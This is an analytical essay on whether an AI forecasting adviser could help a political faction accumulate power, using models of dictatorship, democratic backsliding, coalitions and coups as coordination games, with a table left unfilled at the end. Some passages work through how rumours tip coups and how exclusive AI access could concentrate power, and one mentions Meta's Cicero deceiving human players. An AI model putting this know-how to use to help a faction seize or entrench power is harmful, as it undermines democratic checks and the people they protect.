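*Power Sharing and Leadership Dynamics in Authoritarian Regimes* (Svolik 2009) models a dictator who governs with a group of allies. No court can enforce their agreement to share power, so the allies' only protection is the threat of a coup. The dictator tries to gain power at their expense, in ways they can only partly observe. A coup is dangerous and may fail, so they hesitate to launch one on mere suspicion. Each power grab that goes unpunished makes a later coup less likely to succeed. A dictator who survives long enough becomes so strong that his allies can no longer credibly threaten him. Svolik calls this an established dictatorship, as opposed to a contested one.

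Suppose A's leader rules in this way and takes something from his allies each year, such as their say over promotions. They notice 30% of the time, and when they do, they rebel if they have at least a 40% chance of winning. Their chance of winning starts at 70% and falls by 10 points a year. The leader's risk of losing power is 21% in the first year (30% of 70%), then 18%, 15% and 12%. After that his allies never rebel, because their chance of winning is 30% or less.

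The leader has a 48% chance of getting that far. If a better adviser reduced the chance of his allies noticing to 25%, this would rise to 55%. If the allies had the better adviser and noticed 35% of the time, it would fall to 42%. The differences are modest, but they come from only four decisions, and a leader who gets through them never faces that danger again.

Svolik's evidence fits the model. Of 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power unconstitutionally, insiders removed 205, and the risk of a coup fell the longer a leader had ruled. But the average risk would fall over time even if no ruler grew stronger, because weak rulers tend to be removed sooner. If half of all rulers faced a 30% risk every year and the other half 5%, the average among those still in power would be 17.5% in the first year and about 11% in the fifth.

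Rulers probably differ from the start. In *The Rush To Personalize*, Timoneda, Escribà-Folch and Chin review studies that link personal rule to oil revenue, foreign backing and divisions among the people who seized power together. They also object that many power grabs are easy to see, such as when a ruler appoints loyalists or creates his own paramilitary force, so secrecy can't be the whole explanation.

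They argue that rulers gain power in jumps after failed coups. By then, the ruler knows who is disloyal and has a reason to act, and his remaining allies are less willing to challenge him. Using data on dictatorships in 114 countries from 1946 to 2010, they found large and fairly rapid increases in rulers' personal power after failed coups, but not after failed assassinations or the outbreak of civil wars.

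In Libya, Muammar Gaddafi at first shared power with a council of 12 officers, and by 1974 he had given up his administrative posts. Some council members attempted a coup in 1975 and failed. Gaddafi then cut the council to five members, abolished it in 1977, and gave sensitive security posts to members of his tribe. Faction A might likewise gain more power from one failed challenge than from years of small wins, even without a better forecaster.

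Allies can stop A's political gains from accumulating only while they keep some means of resistance. Boix and Svolik (2009) argue that power-sharing in dictatorships ultimately depends on the allies' ability to threaten rebellion. Meng, Paine and Powell (2023) similarly distinguish sharing the spoils from having a way to enforce the deal. A partner who receives a salary and a title from A, but has no votes or troops of their own, can do little to restrain A.

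Luo (2023), in *Self-Enforcing Power Dynamics*, defines a ruler's power as the chance of defeating the opposition in a conflict. The ruler can increase this power only up to a limit set by circumstances. If that limit is low, A could take all the power available to it and still be removable.

### Elected leaders who weaken the checks on them

In a democracy, the closest equivalent to Svolik's small grabs is executive aggrandizement, in which an elected leader weakens the institutions that constrain the government, usually one at a time and by legal means. In *On Democratic Backsliding*, Bermeo (2016) found that this had become more common since the Cold War, while open-ended coups and blatant election-day fraud had declined. Executive aggrandizement is hard to resist because legislatures and elections give it legitimacy.

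Haggard and Kaufman (2021), in *The Anatomy of Democratic Backsliding*, studied 16 cases of backsliding and identified three causes: polarization, the leader's control of the legislature, and the gradual pace of the leader's abuses, which divides and disorients the opposition. Each step may seem too small to justify forcing a crisis. By the time opponents agree that the leader is dangerous, they may have lost the court or election commission that could have helped them.

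Venezuela shows how one gain can lead to another. The opposition boycotted the 2005 legislative election, and supporters of President Hugo Chávez won every seat. In 2009 their assembly passed a new electoral law, and in 2010 his party won 98 of 165 seats with about 48% of the vote. The opposition recovered and won two-thirds of the seats in 2015, but Chávez's successor kept the government's gains in the courts, and a loyal supreme court then blocked the new assembly's decisions.

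The opposition itself chose to boycott. *When Does Backsliding Lead to Breakdown* examines how the strategies of such oppositions affect whether democracy survives, given that they can't be sure how far a leader will go.

*Democracy in Trouble* pairs countries where democracy survived an elected leader's attack with similar countries where it didn't. The leaders used much the same tactics, but those who failed made critical errors, including policy blunders and miscalculations that lost them their positions. Those who succeeded largely avoided or limited such errors. This is some of the most direct evidence that better judgment could help someone dismantle a democracy. But it is easy to call a decision a critical error once the leader has fallen, so the comparison probably overstates how much judgment mattered. A fair test would grade the decisions before anyone knew the outcome.

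Incumbents have other ways to stay in office. Egorov and Sonin (2014), in *Incumbency Advantage in Non-Democracies*, note that incumbents in flawed democracies can keep credible challengers off the ballot, commit fraud or even kill their main opponents. Even if they win such an election, protests may force them out. *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, a dissertation with data from 1945 to 2024, found that leaders who extended their rule by manipulating the system lasted longer than those who took power in coups. That may be partly because only leaders with a firm hold on office can extend their terms.

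### Coalitions against the strongest

A gain can also turn A's partners against it. *Formal Models of Nondemocratic Politics* (Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik, 2016) describes a model by Acemoglu and colleagues in which any group can expel the others if it has more total power than they do. The survivors divide the spoils in proportion to their power, and nobody can make a binding promise not to expel someone later.

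Suppose four people have powers of 3, 4, 5 and 10. The strongest can't expel the other three, whose combined power is 12, but they can expel the strongest. They can do so safely because none of them could then expel the other two. If two of them instead joined the strongest to expel the third, the strongest could then expel them both, because 10 exceeds the combined power of any two. The three therefore expel the strongest. Acemoglu and colleagues compare this to the fall of Lavrentiy Beria, the Soviet security chief whom other leaders removed after Stalin's death.

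The same rules show what happens if A grows while its three rivals stay at 3, 4 and 5.

| A's power | Who survives | A's share of the spoils |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | A and the rivals with 3 and 4 | 39% |
| 6 | The three rivals | 0 |
| 10 | The three rivals | 0 |
| 13 | A alone | 100% |

A is a useful partner when its power is at 4.5. Between 5 and 12, its rivals do better without it, and above 12 they can't stop it. If A grows slowly, it therefore spends a long time in the range where its rivals have both a reason to combine against it and the strength to succeed. A sudden jump, like the one after a failed coup, could take A past that range.

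Real coalitions form less reliably than those in the model, where everyone knows everyone's strength and acts on it at once. The oppositions in Haggard and Kaufman's cases were divided and disoriented. A stronger actor can also protect A. If someone with a power of 20 joins the original four, all five survive. A, which has a power of 10, won't help remove the newcomer, because the others would remove A next.

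### Elections, courts and term limits

Institutions can take back A's gains without anyone forming a coalition. Elections put seats at risk again, term limits remove leaders, and courts can overrule both leaders and voters. In 2010, for example, Colombia's Constitutional Court stopped a referendum that would have allowed a popular president, Álvaro Uribe, to seek a third term.

How much this slows A depends on what share of its lead it loses each year. Suppose A has 50 of 100 seats in the assembly and needs 67 to rewrite the constitution. It contests 25 decisions a year, and each win beyond its losses is worth one seat. A then gains an average of 2 seats a year in the low case and 7 in the high case. If it gains $g$ seats a year and loses a fraction $d$ of its existing lead, the lead stops growing, on average, at

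$$\frac{g}{d}.$$

If A loses a third of its lead each year, it levels off at 56 seats in the low case. In the high case it would level off at 71, but it reaches 67 first, in the fifth year. To ever reach 67 seats on average, A must lose less than 12% of its lead a year in the low case and less than 41% in the high case. Whether rivals can win back a third of A's lead each year may therefore matter more than the exact size of A's edge.

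But an average leaves out luck, which typically moves the result by 5 seats a year in this example. Once the low-case faction has leveled off at 56 seats, luck would put it at 67 or more in about one year in 20, compared with about one year in 180 for a faction with no edge. If A can use one such year to change the rules permanently, institutions that work well on average may still fail to protect B.

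### Opponents who choose at random

B can also make itself harder to predict. Suppose B can hold a vote on Tuesday or Thursday, and A can bring its absent members to the capital on only one of those days. A wins if it picks the right day. Game theorists call this kind of contest matching pennies. If B chooses Tuesday with probability $q$ and A prepares for Tuesday with probability $s$, A's chance of winning is

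$$qs + (1-q)(1-s).$$

If B tosses a coin, $q$ is one half and the formula gives one half for every value of $s$, so even a very good adviser gives A no advantage. If B instead chooses Tuesday 60% of the time, A can win 60% of the votes by always preparing for Tuesday.

The coin toss protects B only if its result stays secret. If B has to tell forty members which day to attend, A may find out.

Being unpredictable can also mean giving up a better option. Suppose that surprising A is worth 1 to B, and that holding the vote on Tuesday is worth an extra 0.4 whether or not A is ready. Against a rival who guesses blindly, B would always choose Tuesday and average 0.9. Against a rival who predicts this, always choosing Tuesday would earn B only 0.4. Choosing the day by coin toss guarantees B an average of 0.7, so A's adviser has lowered B's average by 0.2 even though A still wins only half of the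 votes. A's success rate can therefore understate how much its adviser helps, because it leaves out the good options that B has given up. If Tuesday were worth an extra 1 or more, B should choose it every time, even if A can predict it.

Politicians have to be predictable to their allies. A coalition partner wants to know how they will vote, and an officer wants to know that good service leads to promotion. Politicians can randomize the timing of a vote much more easily than their policy on pensions. People are also bad at being random. In *Minimax Play at Wimbledon* (2001), Walker and Wooders found that even professional tennis players changed the direction of their serves too often for the pattern to be random.

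### What poker and Diplomacy show

Poker players also need to be unpredictable, because someone who never bluffs reveals every strong hand by betting on it. In January 2017 Libratus, a program that Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm built at Carnegie Mellon University, played 120,000 hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em against four professionals. In the evenings, the professionals compared notes and looked for weaknesses in the program's play. Overnight, Libratus computed better responses to the kinds of bet they had used most against it.

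Libratus won by an average of 0.147 big blinds per hand (the big blind is the larger of two compulsory opening bets). Brown and Sandholm reported a p-value of 0.0002 if the hands are treated as independent. This implies luck typically moved a single hand's result by about 14 big blinds, almost a hundred times the average gain. Relative to luck, this edge is about the same as winning 50.5% of even-money bets.

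A poker player with that edge needs about 25,000 hands to be 95% sure of finishing ahead. A faction that makes 25 important decisions a year would need a thousand years to make that many, although one political decision may involve much more skill than one hand of poker. The four professionals played 30,000 hands each, and even that didn't settle every match. Dong Kim, who did best of the four, lost about $86,000 in chips, but luck alone would typically move the total by about $240,000.

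So a small edge can accumulate against skilled opponents who adapt. But Libratus didn't depend on forecasting what its opponents would do. It calculated a strategy close to one that nobody could beat in the long run, and it profited from their mistakes. Opponents who made no mistakes would have broken even. The people Libratus played also couldn't leave the table or change the rules, as B often can.

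Pluribus, a later program by Brown and Sandholm, beat professionals at six-player tables in 2019. It won 0.048 big blinds per hand over 10,000 hands (p = 0.028), after a statistical correction removed much of the effect of luck. Players have weaker theoretical guarantees against losing in games with more than two players, because their opponents can combine against them, but poker's rules forbid deliberate collusion.

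In the board game Diplomacy, seven players negotiate in private, make alliances and often break them. In 2022 Meta's program Cicero played 40 online games against 82 people and averaged 25.8% of the points in a game, compared with an equal share of 14.3%. That edge was large enough to be detectable in 40 games. Even if the winner of each game had taken all the points, luck would typically have moved Cicero's average by only about 7 percentage points.

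Cicero's success shows that a stronger player doesn't always provoke a coalition that defeats it. However, its opponents didn't know they were facing a program, and most had little chance to learn its habits. B would know who its rival was and remember past betrayals. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024) found in about two dozen further games that Cicero consistently outplayed people through its strategy but struggled to deceive and persuade them. A political adviser with the same weakness might choose good moves but be unable to win the allies needed to carry them out.

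### Who else has the tools

B can also get a better adviser of its own. Forethought argues that if everyone had access to advanced AI, a small group would still find it hard to take over a country, because others could keep it in check. The danger comes from exclusive access, because a leader who alone had a large and highly skilled AI workforce could win elections by wide margins, form valuable alliances and find legal loopholes for removing checks on power.

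Forethought expects access to the most powerful AI systems to narrow. Rising costs could leave few companies able to build them, and AI that improves AI could widen the leader's advantage. A government might also merge the remaining projects on security grounds. Inside a project, executives or officials could keep the most powerful systems to themselves and hide what those systems can do. Forethought recommends sharing strategic capabilities with the public or, if that is too dangerous, with auditors, many people inside the project, and both the executive and the legislature.

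This argument concerns AI far more capable than today's forecasting tools, which are much more widely available. If A's adviser is a commercial service such as FutureSearch, B can probably buy the same one cheaply. Sales to governments are more worrying, because a ruling party could use a state-funded service while the opposition has to pay for its own. The supplier might also give the government a more capable version. But if the government shared its forecasts with the legislature, the legislature would be better able to check it.

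If a supplier refuses to serve B, or the government forbids it from doing so, B can use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimates that, as of May 29th, 2026, the best of these had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. Epoch AI puts the gap at 8 points on its index of general capability, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

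The gap varies with the task and how it is measured. In October 2026, Epoch AI put it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities. Interconnects says the gap on Epoch's general index has stayed at roughly three to seven months since DeepSeek released R1, but warns that such measures test models in simplified conditions. *How far behind are open models* argues that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, so a measured gap of four months would actually be closer to eight. None of these estimates covers political forecasting.

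If A always has the newest model and B always has one four months older, A keeps its edge for as long as that gap lasts, not just for the eight or so decisions that a faction with 25 important decisions a year makes in four months. The size of the edge depends on how fast forecasting improves. Between the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026, leading bots gained about 19 points on Metaculus's professionals, or roughly 6 every four months. On questions that B rates at 50%, a 6-point lead corresponds to winning about 67% of even bets if A's insight is spread evenly. From spring to summer 2026 the bots gained only about 1 point, which corresponds to 57%, and even that gain may have been chance. These are rough comparisons between tournaments with different questions, and part of the improvement probably came from the software around the models. If forecasting is nearing its limit, though,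 a four-month delay will put B at less and less of a disadvantage.

Epoch's estimate also doesn't measure how far an AI company's unreleased systems are ahead of those it sells. Forethought notes that companies use new models internally for months before releasing them. An executive's lead over someone using an open model would therefore be that delay plus the gap between open and closed models.

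When factions A and B use the same model as an adviser, following its advice too closely can put either one at a disadvantage. B could describe A's situation to the model, ask what A should do, and prepare for that move. A would then have to depart from the model's recommendations often enough that B couldn't reliably predict its actions.

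## Coups as coordination problems

During a coup, each officer must choose a side, often within hours, and the right choice depends on what hundreds of others are about to choose. An adviser that predicts votes and resignations well may be much less useful here, because the officers are all trying to predict one another.

### Why officers join the side they expect to win

In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh treats a coup as a coordination game, a situation in which each person's best choice is to do what they expect the others to do. Most officers want to end up on the winning side and avoid fighting their colleagues. An officer who dislikes a coup may therefore join it if he thinks the rest of the army will.

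Orbach (2017), in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, contrasts the coordination account with two older ones. Edward Luttwak's study treats a coup as a battle, which the more competent side is likely to win. Singh objects that both sides hold back because they want to rule the country without ruining it, and that the losers usually surrender or flee. Other writers treat a coup as an election in which each officer backs the side he agrees with, but most of the Ghanaian officers Singh interviewed said their political beliefs had little to do with their choice.

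| Account | What decides the outcome | What an adviser would have to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Battle | Strength and skill | Who commands which troops |
| Election | Officers' opinions | Whom they prefer |
| Coordination | Officers' expectations | Whom they think the others will back |

According to Beth Rabinowitz, who reviewed the book in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, Singh models the choice with a game called the battle of the sexes. Both players would rather act together than apart, but they disagree about what to do. Suppose two colonels command the only regiments in a capital. The first prefers the government and the second prefers the coup. Each values ending up together on his preferred side at 3, together on the other side at 2, and on opposite sides at 0. If the first colonel thinks the second will join the coup with probability $q$, he should join too when

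$$2q > 3(1-q),$$

which means when $q$ is above 60%. The second colonel should join when he puts the chance of the first joining above 40%. Their opinions matter, since they move the point at which each man changes sides, but a strong enough belief about the other outweighs them.

### How good Singh's evidence is

According to the Naval War College's page on Naunihal Singh, his book draws on 300 hours of interviews and a statistical analysis of 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000. Singh also examines seven cases from Ghana and one from the Soviet Union in detail.

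One of Singh's main statistical findings is that coups led by senior officers succeed more often. He argues that generals can use their connections to convince everyone else that the outcome is settled. Albrecht and colleagues found the same pattern when they classified plotters by their place in the political elite instead of by rank alone. But generals also command more soldiers, so they would also succeed more often if coups were decided like battles. The interviews are better evidence for Singh's explanation, although officers looking back may prefer to say they were protecting their men rather than acting on their politics.

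John Chin, whose team compiles a dataset called Colpus, reaches a similar view in allAfrica's *Madagascar's Military Power Grab Shows Africa's Coup Problem*. He writes that in a typical attempt, much of the military stays neutral until it sees who is likely to win, and force is rarely decisive. Coups succeed 85% of the time when nobody threatens force, but less than 40% of the time when more than 1,000 people die. These figures are of limited use for forecasting because the number of deaths depends partly on how much resistance the coup meets, which nobody knows at the start.

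Orbach objects that Singh's data leave out the coups of the 1920s and 1930s, that seven of his eight detailed cases come from one country, and that he dismisses ideology too quickly. In July 1944, both the officers who tried to kill Hitler and their opponents assumed that German soldiers would not follow the plotters while he lived. Once it was clear he had survived, assurances that the whole army had joined the plot were no longer believable. Singh could fairly answer that ideology worked here by shaping what officers expected of one another, but then an adviser who ignored ideology would have misjudged those expectations.

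The Strategy Bridge review raises a similar problem with a 1967 coup attempt in Ghana. Singh argues that the plotters nearly won by spreading confusion, but the attempt collapsed when loyal middle-ranking officers arrested them. Some officers evidently act on loyalty, and the theory works best for those who feel little or none.

### How often coups happen and succeed

*Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) defines a coup attempt as an illegal and overt attempt by the military or other elites within the state to unseat the sitting executive, and counts it as successful if the perpetrators hold power for at least seven days. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* covers the longest period of the datasets below.

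| Dataset | Period | Attempts | Successful | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powell and Thyne | 1950–2010 | 457 | 227 | 49.7% |
| Singh | 1950–2000 | 471 | 238 | 50.5% |
| Albrecht and colleagues | 1950–2017 | 477 | 229 | 48.0% |
| Colpus | 1946–October 2025 | 601 | 299 | 49.8% |
| Cline Center | 1945–early 2026 | 880 | 472 | 53.6% |

The totals differ partly because researchers define coups differently. Albrecht and colleagues require plotters to hold power for ten days, and they dropped 34 of Powell and Thyne's events and added 37 others. The Cline Center added 66 events that Powell and Thyne had discarded. Monty and Donna Marshall's list, which Albrecht and colleagues compare with their own, has 530 attempts and a success rate of only 40%.

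Coup attempts became less common after peaking in the mid-1960s, but 12 of the 18 between 2003 and 2010 succeeded. Africa has since had a new cluster of coups, with 11 successful military takeovers between 2020 and December 2025, according to allAfrica's *Coup Contagion*. Powell has provisionally added an attempt in Niger on August 29th, 2026, to the dataset and expects to revise it substantially.

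A success rate near 50% is consistent with individual attempts having very different chances of success. If every attempt had a 50% chance, no adviser could average a Brier score below 0.25. If half of all attempts had an 80% chance and half had a 20% chance, the overall success rate would still be 50%, but an adviser that could tell the two groups apart would average 0.16.

The success rate also overstates the chances of someone still planning a coup, because these counts leave out plots that never became attempts. The Cline Center lists 281 such conspiracies separately. Counting them as failures lowers its success rate to 41%, and many other plots were presumably never discovered.

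*Coups and regimes*, which uses a later version of Powell and Thyne's data, counts 491 coup attempts in more than 12,000 country-years, or about 4%. An analyst who gave every country a 4% chance every year would have a Brier score of about 0.04, which looks excellent, but the forecasts would give no warning of when or where an attempt was more likely.

Some countries face a higher risk of coups than others. In *The Myth of the Coup Contagion* (2022), Singh argues that recent coups are not spreading from one country to the next. The broadcaster PRI (2022) quotes the three factors he considers important: a recent history of successful coups, low economic development, and a regime that is neither very democratic nor very authoritarian. All three change slowly, so they help an analyst decide which countries to watch but not predict the week of a coup.

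Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* recounts its author's forecast that another coup in Lesotho was unlikely, which she based on surveys showing that most people there rejected military rule. She later concluded that she had been "totally wrong" to treat earlier public opinion as a guide to how people would respond to a coup.

### Focal points and common knowledge

Officers who want to choose the same side need some way to predict which side that will be. The economist Thomas Schelling studied this kind of problem in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if the two couldn't communicate. Most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Noon is no better than one o'clock for a meeting, but people expect one another to think of it. Schelling called such outcomes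 focal points.

The emperor provided the focal point during the attempted coup in Tokyo in February 1936. Junior officers had assassinated political and military leaders and occupied much of the city center. On the first day the army's leadership was divided, and according to Orbach, some undecided officers had begun to think the rebels would win. Then the emperor ordered the army to put the rebellion down. Even the rebels regarded his authority as divine, so every officer could expect the others to obey. The rebels' soldiers deserted over the next few days.

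It also mattered that each officer knew the others had heard the order. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. If ten colonels each receive a private letter saying that the army is loyal, none can be sure that the others received one. Hearing the same message together in one room would remove that doubt. According to the Good Authority review, Singh's argument owes much to the political scientist Michael Chwe's work on common knowledge.

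A private forecast works like one of the letters. If faction A's adviser correctly predicts that nine of the ten colonels will stay loyal, the faction is better informed, but the colonels' expectations do not change.

### Where small changes in belief matter

Economists use models called global games to study how people coordinate when each has slightly different information. In a simple version, a coup succeeds if at least a share $s$ of officers join it, so $s$ measures the regime's strength. An officer who joins loses $c$ whatever happens and gains 1 if the regime falls, while an officer who stays out gets 0.

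If everyone knew $s$ exactly, any regime with strength between 0 and 1 could fall or survive, depending on whether the officers all expected one another to join or to stay out.

Now suppose each officer has his own very precise but imperfect estimate of $s$, and joins if that estimate is below some cutoff. An officer whose estimate is exactly at the cutoff must be indifferent, so for him the chance that the regime falls must equal the cost, $c$. He doesn't know whether his estimate is high or low compared with everyone else's. As far as he can tell, the share of officers with lower estimates, who will join, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The chance that this share exceeds $s$ is $1-s$. Therefore

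$$1-s = c, \qquad \text{so} \qquad s = 1-c.$$

A regime falls if its strength is below $1-c$ and survives if it is above. If joining costs 0.4, the dividing line is 60%.

Suppose the officers' estimates are wrong by up to 5 points in either direction, with all errors in that range equally likely. The dividing line is still 60%, and officers join if their estimate is below 61%. A false rumor then makes the regime look 3 points weaker to everyone, and nobody suspects this.

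| Share of officers the coup needs | Share who join without the rumor | Result | Share who join with the rumor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 100% | Falls | 100% | Falls |
| 58% | 80% | Falls | 100% | Falls |
| 62% | 40% | Survives | 70% | Falls |
| 66% | 0% | Survives | 30% | Survives |
| 80% | 0% | Survives | 0% | Survives |

The rumor brings down only regimes with strengths between 60% and about 63%.

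A better adviser also helps most with regimes near the line. Suppose A's adviser can estimate a regime's strength to within 5 points and B's analysts to within 10. If strengths are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the adviser puts the regime on the wrong side of the line 2.5% of the time and B's analysts 5%. But if people attempt coups only against regimes with strengths between 50% and 70%, the error rates rise to 12.5% and 25%, which would give A a large advantage on those attempts.

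That advantage depends on the regime having a fixed strength that an adviser can measure beforehand. In a real coup, officers watch one another and change their minds. If public news is precise enough compared with what officers know privately, they can also all coordinate on it, and a regime of the same strength could again either survive or fall. An adviser would then have to predict the news and how officers will interpret it.

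### Moscow in 1991 and Cotonou in 2025

In August 1991, senior Soviet officials detained President Mikhail Gorbachev and tried to seize power. Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, led the resistance. An adviser who relied on the battle account or Singh's finding about rank would have expected the plotters to win. They controlled much more force than Yeltsin, and according to the Strategy Bridge review, all the high-level officers supported them.

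Yeltsin's side tried to convince the public and the army that the plotters were feeble old men whose soldiers were deserting them. Orbach, summarizing Singh's account, calls this an extensive campaign of misinformation. The plotters became almost certain that their troops would disobey an order to attack the parliament, and canceled the attack at the last moment. The coup, which had removed Gorbachev for three days, collapsed soon afterward.

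It is unclear whether anyone could have predicted this outcome a week earlier. It depended on whether soldiers would obey an order that most of them had probably never expected to receive, and that depended on what they heard that week. The plotters were best placed to judge whether the troops would obey, but even their judgment can't be checked, because they expected disobedience and withdrew the order.

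In Benin, the outcome was easier to predict once the attempt had begun. On December 7th, 2025, soldiers attacked President Patrice Talon's residence in Cotonou and announced on state television that they had removed him. UNDP's *Beyond Coup Events* (2026) calls this the country's most serious political crisis in decades. A forecaster who looked for recent successful coups would therefore probably have given Benin a fairly low chance of an attempt that month.

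After the broadcast, Talon was still free, and the coup's leader was a lieutenant colonel. Someone who knew only that the soldiers held the television station might have expected them to win. ModernGhana's *ECOWAS condemns attempted coup in Benin, calls for respect of democratic constitution* (2025) reports that the interior minister said in a video the same day that only a small group had mutinied and the army remained loyal. ECOWAS, the West African regional bloc, also condemned the coup that day. By evening Talon was on television telling the country that the situation was "completely under control", according to Vanguard's *Benin hunts soldiers behind failed coup* (2025).

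Benin's government had the best information, because it knew where the president was and could find out which commanders still took its orders. Foreign help was harder to foresee. ECOWAS had threatened to intervene after the 2023 coup in Niger but did not, whereas this time Nigeria carried out air strikes and sent troops. The strikes make Benin an imperfect example of coordination, because force may have decided the outcome as much as expectations did.

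Sometimes even specialists can't tell which side soldiers will take. During Niger's August 2026 mutiny, an analyst told AP (2026) that it was unclear whether some forces heading for the capital were coming to support the mutineers or the ruling junta. The junta survived with help from Russia's Africa Corps, and by August 30th the capital appeared calm, according to ABC News' *Inside the 24-hour mutiny that threatened Niger's ruling junta* (2026).

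Long-term conditions are easier to see, but they don't show when a coup will happen. UNDP traces Madagascar's coup of October 2025 to decades of weak institutions, followed by disputed elections and then protests over water and power cuts. In its data, trust in Madagascar's courts had fallen to 0.081 out of 10 by 2023, the lowest score in Africa. But UNDP chose three countries that had already had a crisis, so its paper can't show how many countries with similar problems had no coup. The useful short-term signal came on October 11th, when part of an elite army unit joined the protesters, three days before the military took power.

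### Forecasts that change what they predict

A forecast of a coup can affect the officers who hear and believe it, and may then make itself true or false, whereas a bettor's forecast of a football match doesn't affect the players.

Suppose a coup is under way, and a trusted forecaster publishes the chance that it will succeed. If the figure is below 50%, most officers stay loyal and the true chance is 10%. If it is 50% or higher, most defect and the true chance is 80%. Two forecasters could therefore publish 10% and 80% for the same coup, and each would be well calibrated if officers listened to that forecaster alone.

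Suppose the forecast concerns a mutiny over unpaid wages. If the published chance is 30% or higher, the government pays the soldiers and the true chance falls to 10%. If the published chance is lower, the government doesn't pay, and the true chance is 60%. No published figure would be accurate. A forecast of 60% would be correct if kept secret, but publishing it would lower the chance to 10%.

In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed that at least one accurate public forecast exists if people's reactions change the outcome smoothly as the forecast changes. For example, if the true chance of a mutiny is 60% minus half the published forecast, a forecast of 40% will be accurate.

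These effects make it harder to judge an adviser by its record. An adviser whose warning prevented a mutiny would get a bad Brier score because the mutiny it predicted didn't happen. Another could get a good score simply because officers believed its forecast. An assessor should therefore score forecasts that stayed private separately from those that reached the people they were about.

Predicting expectations in a coup is also a different ability from shaping them. A's adviser might know exactly what the colonels think but have no means of changing it, while B forecasts badly but has a leader whom everyone believes. In 1991, Yeltsin won by changing what others expected. If A became famous for accurate forecasts, it might gain some of that power too, because people would take its prediction of its own victory seriously. But officers would know that A had a reason to lie, and A could lose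 its reputation for accuracy after one false prediction.

### What defenders gain from the same foresight

A government under attack also benefits from knowing what officers expect, because if it is close to the threshold, it can survive without winning over every officer. In the model above, the government falls if 62% of officers join the coup, and the false rumor leads 70% to join. The officers underestimate the government's strength by 3 points. If the government can persuade them to correct just one of those points, only 60% join and it survives.

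The correction has to be public, so that each officer knows the others have heard it, and it has to be hard to fake. Singh told WNYC Studios' *Breaking News Consumers Handbook* that claims to control the country are usually premature and meant to "create self-fulfilling expectations". He added that reporters reinforce those expectations by writing about "the military" when one faction is fighting another. Naming the faction and the commanders who have not joined it would give undecided officers a more accurate picture.

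Turkey's government was able to answer such a claim in 2016. Soldiers took over the state broadcaster, but President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, whom they had failed to kill, spoke to the nation through an aide's phone. Crowds surrounded the tanks. All the major opposition parties denounced the coup, and their statements were especially credible because they had the least reason to flatter Erdoğan. Orbach thinks the case shows that nobody in a modern country can monopolize the news, and that Singh puts too much weight on a single broadcast and too little on civilians.

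Powell and Thyne exclude rumored plots from their coup data partly because rulers invent or exaggerate them to justify repression. A government that has arrested its critics over imaginary coups will find it harder to convince people of a real one. Private warnings from an adviser avoid this problem because the government can look into unpaid wages or a disloyal unit without accusing anyone.

Defenders can also create a focal point long before a crisis. If commanders, judges and party leaders have all said publicly that they will refuse unconstitutional orders, an officer who receives one has a reason to expect his colleagues to refuse it too. These commitments also apply when A already governs and gives the order itself. But public signals of loyalty can protect any incumbent, including one that took power by force, as the junta that survived the mutiny in Niger had done in the 2023 coup.

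## How speed of decision matters in a crisis

During a crisis, a good forecast helps faction A only if A can act on it before the situation changes. A faction that acts quickly can also wait for later, more accurate forecasts before committing.

### Boyd's cycle

The best-known theory of speed in conflict comes from John Boyd, an American fighter pilot who became a military theorist. He described decision-making as a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, often called the OODA loop. Orienting means interpreting the observations using what one already knows.

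Boyd claimed that the faster side can leave its rival responding to a situation that no longer exists. Suppose factions A and B both learn at noon that a small party wants a ministry. A needs three hours to act and B needs six. At 3 p.m. A promises the party a new electoral law instead, and the party drops its demand for a ministry before B offers one at 6 p.m. Richards (2018) quotes a description of this as the ability to "change the situation faster than the opponent could comprehend". Boyd also wanted to trap the adversary in "uncertainty, doubt, mistrust, confusion" (quoted in Price, 2023).

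The idea began with air combat in the Korean War. According to Beakley's *Boyd, Aerial Combat and the OODA Loop*, Boyd was trying to explain why American pilots won so many more fights than North Korean ones. Dogfights suit the theory because they involve few people and last only minutes. But the two sides' pilots and aircraft differed in many ways, so their records can't show how much speed of decision contributed.

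Boyd also drew on military history, and his use of it is disputed. Stephen Robinson's book argues that Boyd's historical research was flawed and his conclusions poor, according to *The Blind Strategist*, a review in Strategic Studies Quarterly. The Marine Corps Association's *Evolving the OODA Loop for Strategy* calls some of this criticism hyperbolic, but reports that other scholars find it hard to apply lessons from the cockpit to whole wars.

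The theory's vagueness is a more serious problem for an assessor. In *The Use and Misuse of the OODA Loop*, Rao compares the cycle to Freud's model of the mind and says that it became popular before it had a mature empirical basis. After almost any defeat, someone can say that the loser oriented too slowly. To test the theory, an assessor would have to time both sides' cycles before knowing who won.

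Markets provide clearer evidence that speed can be an advantage. Some of the AI systems that profit on Polymarket do so by reacting first to news. But a political faction usually takes longer to carry out a decision than a trader's computer, which can do it almost instantly.

### What a faster cycle gains

Suppose A's cycle takes six hours: one for analysis and five for sending orders, moving people and waiting for news of the result. If an AI adviser makes the analysis instant, the cycle still takes five hours, so A is only 6/5 = 1.2 times as fast. In general, if a step takes a share $s$ of the cycle and becomes $k$ times faster, the whole cycle becomes faster by a factor of

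$$\frac{1}{(1-s) + s/k}.$$

With $s$ at one-sixth, no value of $k$ can raise this above 1.2.

Speed lets A make more decisions in the same time, with fresher information for each one. In 78 hours, A could make 15 decisions instead of 13. If it has a 54% chance of winning each decision, as in the low case, its chance of winning most of them rises only from 61.6% to 62.4%. The gain is smaller still if the same mistake affects several decisions.

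Fresher information may help more. Suppose there is a 10% chance each hour that A's information will become outdated. A wins 60% of its decisions when its information is still correct and 40% when it isn't.

| Change to the cycle | Length | Speed | Picture still correct when A acts | A's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
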